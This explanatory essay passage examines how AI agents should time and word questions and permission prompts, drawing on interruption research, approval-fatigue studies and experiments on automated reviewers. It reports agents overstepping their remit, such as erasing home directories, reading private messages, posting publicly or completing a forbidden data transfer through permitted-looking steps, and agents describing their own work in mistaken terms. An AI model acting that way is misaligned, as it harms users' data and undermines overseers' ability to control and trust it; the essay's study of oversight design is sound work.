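Horvitz and colleagues also compared a week of two people's email with the log of when they were busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. They calculated these numbers from the logs, so the study doesn't show how the two people would have felt about the delays.

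Their prototype uses a classifier to estimate whether an email's urgency is low, medium or high, and lets users set a different limit for each level. An agent could set the limit more directly, based on whether it can do anything useful before the answer comes. McFarlane's mediated version instead capped the number of waiting puzzles at six. An agent that asks many questions could use both limits.

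### How well software finds a breakpoint

In the experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey and by Iqbal and Bailey, a person who knew exactly what the task was watched the screen and decided when to interrupt. Software has to infer the task from clicks, keystrokes and window changes. Rules like those of the Microsoft users are easy to write, but they detect activity more easily than concentration.

Iqbal and Bailey recorded people at work, had observers review the recordings, and built statistical models to detect breakpoints without recognizing the task (*Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, 2007). They tried such models on new tasks in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007). The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but did poorly at telling the three sizes apart. People were still less frustrated and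 reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. This second study is better evidence for agents than the earlier experiments because it tested automatic detection as well as timing.

Deployment is harder because the Oasis system needs a plug-in for each application to detect medium and fine breakpoints. Iqbal and Bailey built plug-ins for a diagram editor and a programming tool. Without a plug-in, Oasis can detect only coarse breakpoints, from operating system events such as a switch to another program. The researcher's word processor would need its own plug-in before the agent could tell the end of a paragraph from a pause in the middle of one.

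An imperfect detector can still be useful. If it misses a breakpoint, the question waits for the next one or for the limit. If it reports a breakpoint that isn't there, the researcher gets the question at a bad moment, as she often would with immediate delivery. The agent needs no detector when the researcher opens its window herself, because she has already left her paper, and it can show her everything it is holding.

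### Delivering questions in batches

Holding questions also groups them, so the researcher goes through the fixed part of an interruption less often. Under the earlier assumptions, ten one-line questions asked at random moments take 60 minutes of her time. Delivering each one at a breakpoint would halve that to 30 minutes. Collecting them into hourly rounds at arbitrary moments would take at most 40 minutes over the six-hour job, and holding each round until a breakpoint would reduce this to 22. On these numbers, waiting for breakpoints saves more time than hourly rounds do, and doing both saves the most.

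A schedule also makes interruptions predictable. McFarlane found that players who could better predict interruptions solved each puzzle faster and pressed fewer wrong keys, but left more puzzles unsolved and got to the puzzles later. With hourly rounds, the average question waits half an hour. McFarlane also noticed that some players who had opened the queue felt they had to empty it before returning to the game. That tendency would help an agent with ten questions waiting, if the researcher reads the tenth as carefully as the first.

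Removing alerts seems to go too far. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off email notifications during a two-week field study. According to Iqbal and Bailey's summary, people preferred to keep the notifications, despite the interruptions, rather than check repeatedly for new mail. A silent agent could cause the same problem, because the researcher would not know whether it was working or stuck. The office workers Mark observed often interrupted themselves, and wondering about the agent would give the researcher another reason to do so. If she knows the next questions will come at noon, she has less reason to look before then.

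### What the agent loses by waiting

In the email studies, delay mattered only to the person receiving the message, but an agent that has asked a question may be unable to continue without the answer. If it stops, a wait of 8.6 minutes is a small part of a six-hour job and barely affects the researcher, who is writing anyway. The waits add up when each question depends on the previous answer. Ten such questions would delay the job by 86 minutes, and an agent due to finish at five o'clock might still be waiting for an answer after she had gone home.

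The agent can instead guess and continue while the question waits. Suppose it treats the zeros as real incomes at 10:00 and learns at 10:09 that they mean refusals. It discards nine minutes of its own work. The researcher doesn't lose the 60 minutes assumed for W, because she knows from the question what the agent guessed and doesn't have to hunt for an error. This works only if the agent records which steps depended on the guess and can undo them. The agent can't guess whether it has permission to delete 4,000 rows from the shared database, so deferral is likely to hold up its work more for permission prompts than for clarifying questions.

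A question held until the researcher reaches a stopping point sometimes arrives just as she leaves her desk, which delays the agent further. Suppose a question arrives at 11:50 and the system holds it until she finishes a section at noon. She has nothing left to remember, but she is about to go to lunch. If she leaves for an hour without seeing the question, the agent waits 70 minutes instead of ten. If her calendar shows the lunch break, the system should deliver the question a few minutes before it, even if that means interrupting a paragraph.

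## Why people approve without reading when requests multiply

A well-timed check-in disrupts the researcher less, but it protects her data only if she reads it. Suppose the agent sends 60 permission prompts during the six-hour job, and by the fortieth she clicks "allow" as soon as the window appears. If that prompt is a request to delete 4,000 rows from the shared database, she approves it without reading it and the agent deletes the rows.

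The term "approval fatigue" names this pattern but doesn't explain it. The researcher may have seen so many similar approval windows that she no longer takes in their contents. She may have learned that the agent's requests are almost always harmless. Or she may be trying to finish a section before lunch. All three can be true at once, but what should restore her attention depends on the cause.

| Cause | Her care declines when | Her care should return when |
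|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She keeps seeing the same kind of prompt | She has a break, or the prompt looks different |
| Rarity of real problems | Prompt after prompt turns out to be harmless | A larger share of the prompts matter |
| Lack of time | Other work competes for the same minutes | She has less to do at that moment |

Much of the evidence on these causes comes from hospitals, which had the problem long before AI agents did.

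### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Overriding it is like clicking "allow" on an AI agent's request, because in both cases the person dismisses a check to continue with the job.

In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a later study of one hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors still overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and in other recent studies, the rate was between 91% and 96%.

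Van der Sijs and colleagues point out that doctors often have good reason to override alerts, so these rates may be less alarming than they look. For example, a doctor may have chosen a drug combination deliberately and already be monitoring it. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are careless, that the alerts are poor, or both, and the rate alone can't show which. The same problem comes up with AI agents.

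### Seeing the same prompt again and again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. It can affect even someone who intends to read every prompt.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate habituation from overload, which means more information than a clinician has time or attention to sort through. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013, which included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

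Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by tracking, month by month, how 46 clinicians responded to six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study period. If the clinicians had habituated, they would have followed a new reminder less often after its first months. The researchers found no such decline.

The result is weaker evidence against habituation than it first appears, because a typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and followed about a fifth of them. Clinicians may have stopped looking at the familiar reminder windows long before a new reminder appeared in one, leaving little room for their response to fall further. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

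Research on computer security has found habituation more consistently. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing. A longer 2018 study by Vance and colleagues found that attention to repeated warnings declined and recovered only partly between working days.

People may also carry the habit from one program to another. In a 2010 field experiment on consent dialogs, Böhme and Köpsell concluded that software licences had trained people to accept anything that resembled one. If that is right, years of cookie banners and licence agreements shape how the researcher responds to even the agent's first prompt. Similar-looking prompts add to the problem, since a request to open a folder and a request to delete 4,000 rows may appear in windows that differ by only one line of text.

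### When almost every request is harmless

People also approve without reading when few of the earlier prompts turned out to matter. This is separate from habituation, which depends on how often a person has seen a prompt. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rarely there, a finding known as the prevalence effect. Someone who has found nothing in the last few hundred images may stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

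Judging a command differs from searching an image, but the researcher is in a similar position if 59 of her 60 prompts are harmless. Redesigning the window wouldn't change that.

In hospitals, false alarms have much the same effect. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that track ward patients, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Frequent alarms that needed no action led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

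Ancker and colleagues had no direct measure of how useful each alert was, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician received about the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats. With each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, the clinician was 10% less likely to follow a reminder. This fits the idea that people stop responding to uninformative signals, but it also fits habituation, because a repeated alert is both uninformative and familiar.

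Approving without reading can be rational when the agent rarely proposes anything harmful. Suppose the researcher needs 30 seconds to check a prompt properly, checking always catches a harmful action, and a harmful action would take her an hour to fix, the value assumed earlier for W. Checking then saves her time on average only if more than one prompt in 120 is harmful.

If the harm were larger, such as damage to the shared database that took 40 hours to repair, checking would be worthwhile even if only one prompt in 4,800 were harmful. She would do best to read the requests that could do serious damage and approve the rest without reading them, but she has to look at them all to tell which are which.

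### Too many requests at once

A person who is alert and knows that some requests matter might still not have time to read them. Ancker and colleagues found no connection between how many patients a clinician saw in a year and how often the clinician followed alerts. That doesn't rule out time pressure, because a clinician with more visits in a year may work more days. The number of reminders in a single visit is a better indication of time pressure. With each additional reminder per visit, the clinician was 30% less likely to follow any one of them.

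The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and followed roughly 20% of them. The figures below start from that rate and apply the 30% fall at each step.

| Reminders per visit | Share followed | Reminders followed per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 7% | 0.41 |

On these numbers, a clinician who gets six reminders per visit follows no more of them than a clinician who gets one. But the table compares different clinicians, so it doesn't show what happened when a clinic added reminders. Those who received the most may have had sicker patients or worse reminders, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for illness. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also followed more of the reminders, which complicates the overload explanation.

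Hospital staff themselves blame time pressure, along with bad timing and irrelevance. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, they described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart with a specific goal, and a reminder to update something else is not a priority at that moment. A few said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them. So fatigue is an unreliable sign of whether people are reading alerts. The researcher, too, might feel relaxed about her agent's prompts because she has stopped relying on them.

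### What a 97% approval rate means

The most detailed figures on people supervising agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, software reviews the coding agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users no longer approve them one by one. Anthropic argues that users weren't reviewing the actions anyway. They approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

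Like the override rates in hospitals, the 97% is hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts request something harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 20 and approve 98%. Someone who refused 3% at random without reading any prompts would approve 97% and stop, on average, fewer than one of the 20. The two approval rates are almost the same, so the rate alone doesn't show whether people are reading the prompts. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

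The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same users do object to some things, but it isn't a clean comparison of how carefully they read. A plan contains many choices, so users have more to object to. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a change to one step, while refusing a single command in the middle of a task can stall the work. Even if people read prompts and plans equally carefully, they would probably reject more plans.

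To find out whether people read prompts, someone has to plant a request that deserves refusal and see what happens.

### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

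Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
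| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

Testers also became less careful during the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence that people read less as requests multiply. Habituation, growing confidence in the agent, and tiredness would explain the drop equally well.

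But the decline explains little of the failure. Even if every tester had been as careful as those early in their sessions, about 874 would have approved the command and about 179 would have blocked it. Of the testers who got this clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, more than four in five approved it. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, as Böhme and Köpsell's account suggests, or they may not have cared what happened in an environment that wasn't theirs.

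The 13.6% may not hold for the researcher, who is protecting data that she and her colleagues need. The testers had no files of their own at stake and probably wanted to finish the job. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers, not the same people early and late. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would contain more careless testers from the start.

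Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to justify a product change that lets its agent run for longer, and it compared its software with typical users rather than careful ones. The earlier post more cautiously called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. Even the August post recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

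Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real work. Between May and June 2026, its safety systems flagged some sessions for review, and a model graded how much harm each had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic wants, though it does show that harmful actions get past human approvers.

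### People who refused more often

A smaller experiment, independent of any company, found people far more willing to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, or posting publicly that the user was away.

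The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the seven actions 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven people let it post about the trip. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked the actions 68% of the time.

The two experiments differ on each of the suspected causes. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, so they had little time to habituate. More than a third of those prompts deserved a second look, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one such prompt, which was planted, in a whole session. Yan's participants only had to judge actions, whereas the testers were trying to write code. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

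The set-up could also explain the difference. Before they started, Yan's participants answered questions about which kinds of action they would let an agent take, so they knew what to look out for. The stakes were different too, since Yan counted anything outside the request as overreach, even if it was harmless or useful.

In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. A second group of 44 people judged only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had passed on, including all seven that went too far. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the group that judged all 18. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, six percentage points less than the other group. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but the extra seconds did not appear to help. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting them to ten would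 not reduce fatigue.

A third group set rules in advance and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. When it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

### What developers say about themselves

Two independent surveys from 2026 asked people who use coding agents at work how they handle permission requests. One of them, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the real figure is higher.

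All three causes appear in the interviews. One developer worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a tool meant to save time. A third, with three hours to deliver, said they would read nothing, test the result afterwards and ship it.

About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do limited damage. Rationing attention this way is sensible as long as dangerous requests look dangerous.

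Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from a user's past decisions can learn the wrong preferences from hurried approvals. If the researcher has clicked "allow" 40 times in a hurry, a system that treats those clicks as her preference will learn to let the agent do things she never considered.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven types of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

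Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). Some of them may hear about more incidents because they use agents more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read what they approve, though the survey can't show why.

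These developers may be watching the agent's work instead of reading each request. In the same survey, 57% said that they follow the agent's output and step in when needed, and Anthropic's study of February 2026 found that experienced users approved more automatically and interrupted more often. Someone who watches the work can reasonably approve individual steps quickly, but interrupting is too late once the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as deleting rows from a database with no backup.

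Competing work also contributes. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was weakly correlated with finding it demanding to handle approval requests (0.22) and to monitor agents while doing other things (0.24).

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither counted how many requests anyone received. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers review requests less closely as the number grows in a session, but they leave this for others to test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) builds the same idea into a simulation, which explores what would follow from it but can't confirm it. The main direct observation is therefore the testers' fall from 17% to 5%.

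### Turning the prompts off

Most coding agents let people who are tired of prompts switch them off instead of clicking through them. The hospital review describes the same response among staff, some of whom deliberately disabled alarms.

Anthropic's August post suggests that many users turn off some or all prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. About 62% had used the mode that bypasses prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

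Public reports show the damage that can result when people approve requests without reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as erasing a home directory. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

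Zhong and colleagues then sorted the reports by cause, and a report could have more than one. The model made a mistake in 168 cases, and the software around it failed to prevent the harm in 218. The human reviewer contributed to the harm in 105, just over a third. In 80 of those 105, no one reviewed the action because the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

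The reports can't show how common such damage is, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of sessions in which automatic approval did no harm. Zhong and colleagues had no count of those sessions. Some of the 80 users might also have clicked "allow" if the prompt had appeared, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The reports do show that approval fatigue can't be judged only from the prompts people answer. If the researcher switches off the prompts after the fortieth, her record will contain 40 careful-looking approvals and no sign that she has stopped checking.

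In 31 of the reports, the problem was that the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. One researcher approved "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. She could have read the prompt slowly, with no other work waiting, and still not known what she was allowing.

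## What people need to know to answer an agent's question well

Someone can read an agent's question carefully and still answer it wrongly because the work has changed since she last looked. Suppose that early in the afternoon the agent asks the researcher whether to drop the rows with zero income. She says yes because she remembers the file from that morning, in which the team had typed 0 for refusals. But the agent has since turned those zeros into blanks, and the zeros it is asking about come from another country's file, where they mark people who earn nothing. Her answer would have been right that morning, but now it removes the poorest people from that country's data.

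### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex systems call what she lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, divides it into three levels.

| Level | What the researcher needed to know at one o'clock |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the relevant facts | The zeros are in a different file from the one she dealt with in the morning |
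| Understanding what they mean | In this file, a zero is a real answer from someone with no income |
| Predicting what will happen next | Dropping these rows will make the country look richer than it is |

People tend to lose situation awareness when they hand work to a machine, and they are then slow to step in when it fails. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to make decisions themselves, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is the change from active to passive thinking,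 since people who only watch don't have to work out what is going on.

Someone out of the loop can have trouble noticing that something has gone wrong and trouble working out what state the system is in, according to a presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company. An agent that asks a question removes the first difficulty, but the researcher still has the second. The slides include the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, which may have happened because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the crew misunderstood the state of the system, as the researcher did when giving an answer that suited an earlier state of the work.

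These findings carry over only partly to AI agents. The harm Endsley and Kiris reported was slower decisions, which are not necessarily worse, and the researcher can take as long as she likes to decide about the zeros. But she is probably further out of the loop than someone monitoring a navigation system, because she has been writing a paper instead of watching the agent. She is also unlikely to spend ten minutes catching up on the agent's work if she thinks she already knows the answer.

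Giving people a fuller view of the agent's work helps, but it has side effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent tests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new way of displaying an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. Tang and colleagues found that people who supervised agents operating on-screen interfaces were better at avoiding manipulative designs, but their attention narrowed and the work was more demanding.

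### Asking too often and too seldom

Frequent check-ins would keep the researcher better informed. If she had answered a question about the second country's file at noon, she would have known at one o'clock which zeros the agent meant. But Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, so frequent questions may also make her less careful. If both effects hold, her answers will be best when the agent asks moderately often, rather than constantly or hardly ever.

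Nobody has measured that whole curve for people supervising AI agents. The evidence on too little contact comes mostly from older kinds of automation. Together with the testers' results, it suggests that answers are best at some middle rate of contact, but neither shows what that rate is.

The nearest thing to a direct test involved a robot. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon by arranging paper shapes on a table. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. People could label an arrangement as a house or not a house, or test whether the robot recognized it, and they stopped when they thought it had learned all it could. Each person taught the robot under four different rules about questions:

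- It never asked.
- It asked after every example the person labelled.
- It asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- It asked only when the person invited a question.

When the robot never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept, and people overestimated how much it had learned. When it asked, it learned more accurately and from fewer examples. People also judged its progress more accurately, though they underestimated it and kept teaching after it had finished learning. There was no measurable difference in how well it learned under the three rules that allowed questions.

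The robot's questions seem to have shown the teachers what it didn't yet know, which fits the idea that people are left uninformed when an agent is silent. Constant questions didn't measurably harm the robot's learning, but people felt less in control. They rated that version 4.46 on average, on a scale where 4 meant equal control and 7 meant the robot had complete control. Some felt bombarded or peripheral. One person found it easy "because I didn't have to think". Cakmak and colleagues warn that a teacher who lets the robot lead may stop keeping track of what it knows. Constant questions could therefore also leave a person out of the loop, if she answers each one without following the work as a whole.

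The experiment doesn't show what would happen over a working afternoon. Everyone taught the silent version of the robot first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. Teaching was also their only task, whereas the researcher is trying to write a paper.

Contrary to what Cakmak and colleagues expected, people complied with a larger share of the robot's requests when it asked constantly than when it asked less. This is probably because the robot could request only one change to an arrangement at a time, so some requests were only steps towards a useful example. These made up a larger share of requests when the robot asked less, and people often noticed and declined them. Cakmak and colleagues recommend avoiding such questions because they weaken people's trust that answering is worthwhile.

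Two thirds of the participants preferred the sparing rule that let them invite questions themselves. The rest preferred letting the robot decide when to ask, which took less effort. McFarlane's players also tended to like deciding when to open a puzzle. But a researcher who has to invite every question may have forgotten about the agent by early afternoon.

### What to put in the question

Asking more often is not the only way to keep the researcher informed, since the agent can also put the missing context into the question. Some of the earliest experiments on this used robots. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, examined whether people answer a robot more accurately when its question comes with information about the robot's own state. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010), a follow-up by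 Rosenthal and Dey, picks out the five features that earlier systems had most often used in their questions, and proposes that some combination of them produces the most accurate answers. Applied to the zeros, they would look roughly like this:

| Feature | In the question about the zeros |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The agent states that it can't tell what the zeros mean |
| Amount of context | It gives the country, the number of zeros and what the other files look like |
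| Level of context | It gives a summary, such as "one person in ten", or the raw rows |
| Predicted answer | It states which meaning it thinks more likely |
| Request for feedback | It asks how the researcher can tell, so that it can recognize the next case |

The same three researchers later ran two experiments in which people had tasks to finish in a limited time and could ignore the robot. Goodwin (2012) describes the experiments in a blog post, *Ask The Right Question*. One robot led people through a building and could ask for help in finding a room. People answered more carefully when the robots expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to be aware that the robots were uncertain. The robots also had to word their questions carefully and put them in context to get correct answers. Goodwin doesn't report the size of these effects, so they are a weak basis for choosing among the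 five features.

Context probably matters even more when an AI agent is asking than when a robot in a corridor is. A person can look around the building when a robot asks about a room, but the researcher has to open the agent's files to see them.

Kruijff and Brenner (2009) state two requirements for a robot's question in *Phrasing Questions*, and both apply equally well to AI agents. The listener should be able to tell what the question is about and why the robot is asking it, and what kind of answer the robot is asking for. "How should I handle the zeros?" meets neither requirement, because the researcher can't tell which zeros the agent means or whether it is asking for a fact about the survey or a statistical method. Kruijff and Brenner propose an algorithm for phrasing such questions, but that doesn't show that people answer them more accurately.

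Even a well-worded question can get a poor answer if it comes at a bad time. *Context-Informed Scheduling and Analysis*, a three-week study based on more than 2,500 phone questionnaires, found that people answered more accurately when they were not using the phone and had not just been using it. Answers that took a long time were less likely to be accurate. The researcher may have taken two minutes to reply because she was thinking hard about the zeros, or because she was finishing a sentence at the same time.

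### Prompts that state the consequences

Permission prompts often leave out the context a person needs to answer them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems on the market asked people to approve actions as they came up, and that one coding task could produce dozens of prompts. One of their examples is a request to delete all temporary files in a project. The request is clear, but whether it is safe depends on how the project uses those files.

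The researcher has the same difficulty with the 4,000 rows. Suppose the prompt shows a command that deletes every row on a list named "duplicates". An hour earlier, the agent built that list by matching names and dates of birth, so it includes everyone the survey teams interviewed in two different years. At the start of the job, she told the agent to keep both years. She can't tell from the command that it goes against that instruction.

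Hossain and colleagues studied requests to approve an action that looks acceptable by itself but completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable.

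One prompt design has four parts. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, describes the combined effect of the requested action and the earlier steps in a single statement, and links that statement to those steps. It doesn't label the request as a violation, so the person still has to judge whether it is one.

To test the design, they showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's restriction. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

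| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as in the log version, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

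People shown the short description approved more than half of the requests they should have refused, even though half of all the requests they saw deserved refusal. They also judged their own accuracy poorly. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.210, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The group that saw the consequence did better, at 0.143.

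Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two rows, which test whether organizing those facts helps further, differ by ten decisions out of 120. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the mix of people and scenarios, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. The consequence prompt may therefore be no safer than a full log. People answered the consequence prompt about five seconds faster, and that difference was slightly more certain.

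The consequence prompt seemed to help most in long jobs. After 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 forbidden requests with the prompt and 20 of 60 with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. These subgroups are too small to prove a difference, but a single sentence may be too short to explain that one file came from a second, which came from a third.

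The consequence prompt took people about 17 seconds longer than the short description and reduced forbidden approvals by 31 percentage points. If a harmful action would take the researcher an hour to repair, the consequence prompt saves her time on average only when more than about one request in 66 is harmful. If the repair would take 40 hours, the threshold falls to about one in 2,600. This estimate leaves out the legitimate requests that people refused more often with the consequence prompt, and it assumes that she would read as carefully as volunteers who knew they were there to judge requests. On these numbers, the agent should use the consequence prompt before deleting rows from a shared database but not before opening a folder.

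The volunteers also had the advantage of reading correct statements, which real users won't always have. Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately wrong statements, because people may trust a confident summary instead of checking it. In a test without participants, the software that works out the consequences caught 107 of 120 violations.

Their software builds the statement from its own record of which files the agent read and wrote, never from the agent's account of what it did. An agent that has misunderstood something will describe its work in the same mistaken terms. If it believes that the 4,000 rows are duplicates, it would probably write the consequence as "this removes 4,000 duplicate rows". A record of how it built the list of rows could show that it had matched people across two survey years.

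### Rewriting the question about the zeros

Suppose that at ten o'clock the agent asks, "How should I handle the zeros in the income column?" A better version of the question might be:

> In the file from Chile, 212 of 2,000 people have an income of 0. The other seven files have far fewer zeros, but they all have blanks where people refused to answer. The Chile file has no blanks. Do the zeros mean (A) no income, (B) refused to answer, or (C) some of each? I think B, because it would be odd if nobody in Chile had refused. I'll work on the other files for now. If you haven't replied by 11:00, I'll treat the zeros as refusals and keep a copy of the original column, so I can change it back in a few minutes.

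The opening gives the researcher the agent's findings, including the comparison with the other files, which she would otherwise have had to open all eight to make. She can answer with one letter. The third option is there because the Chilean team might have used 0 for both, and a choice between only A and B would then have pushed her towards a wrong answer.

When the agent states its preference, she only has to confirm it, but she is also more likely to agree without thinking. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI system unless the explanations also made its conclusions easier to check. Here the agent's reason is short and about something she knows, so if she remembers that the Chilean team recorded refusals in a separate column, she can see at once that the agent is wrong.

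The last two sentences let her decide whether to answer now. She can see that the agent isn't stuck, that a late reply will do little harm, and that she has an hour to finish her section. Without them, she would have to leave her paper to find out whether the question was urgent.

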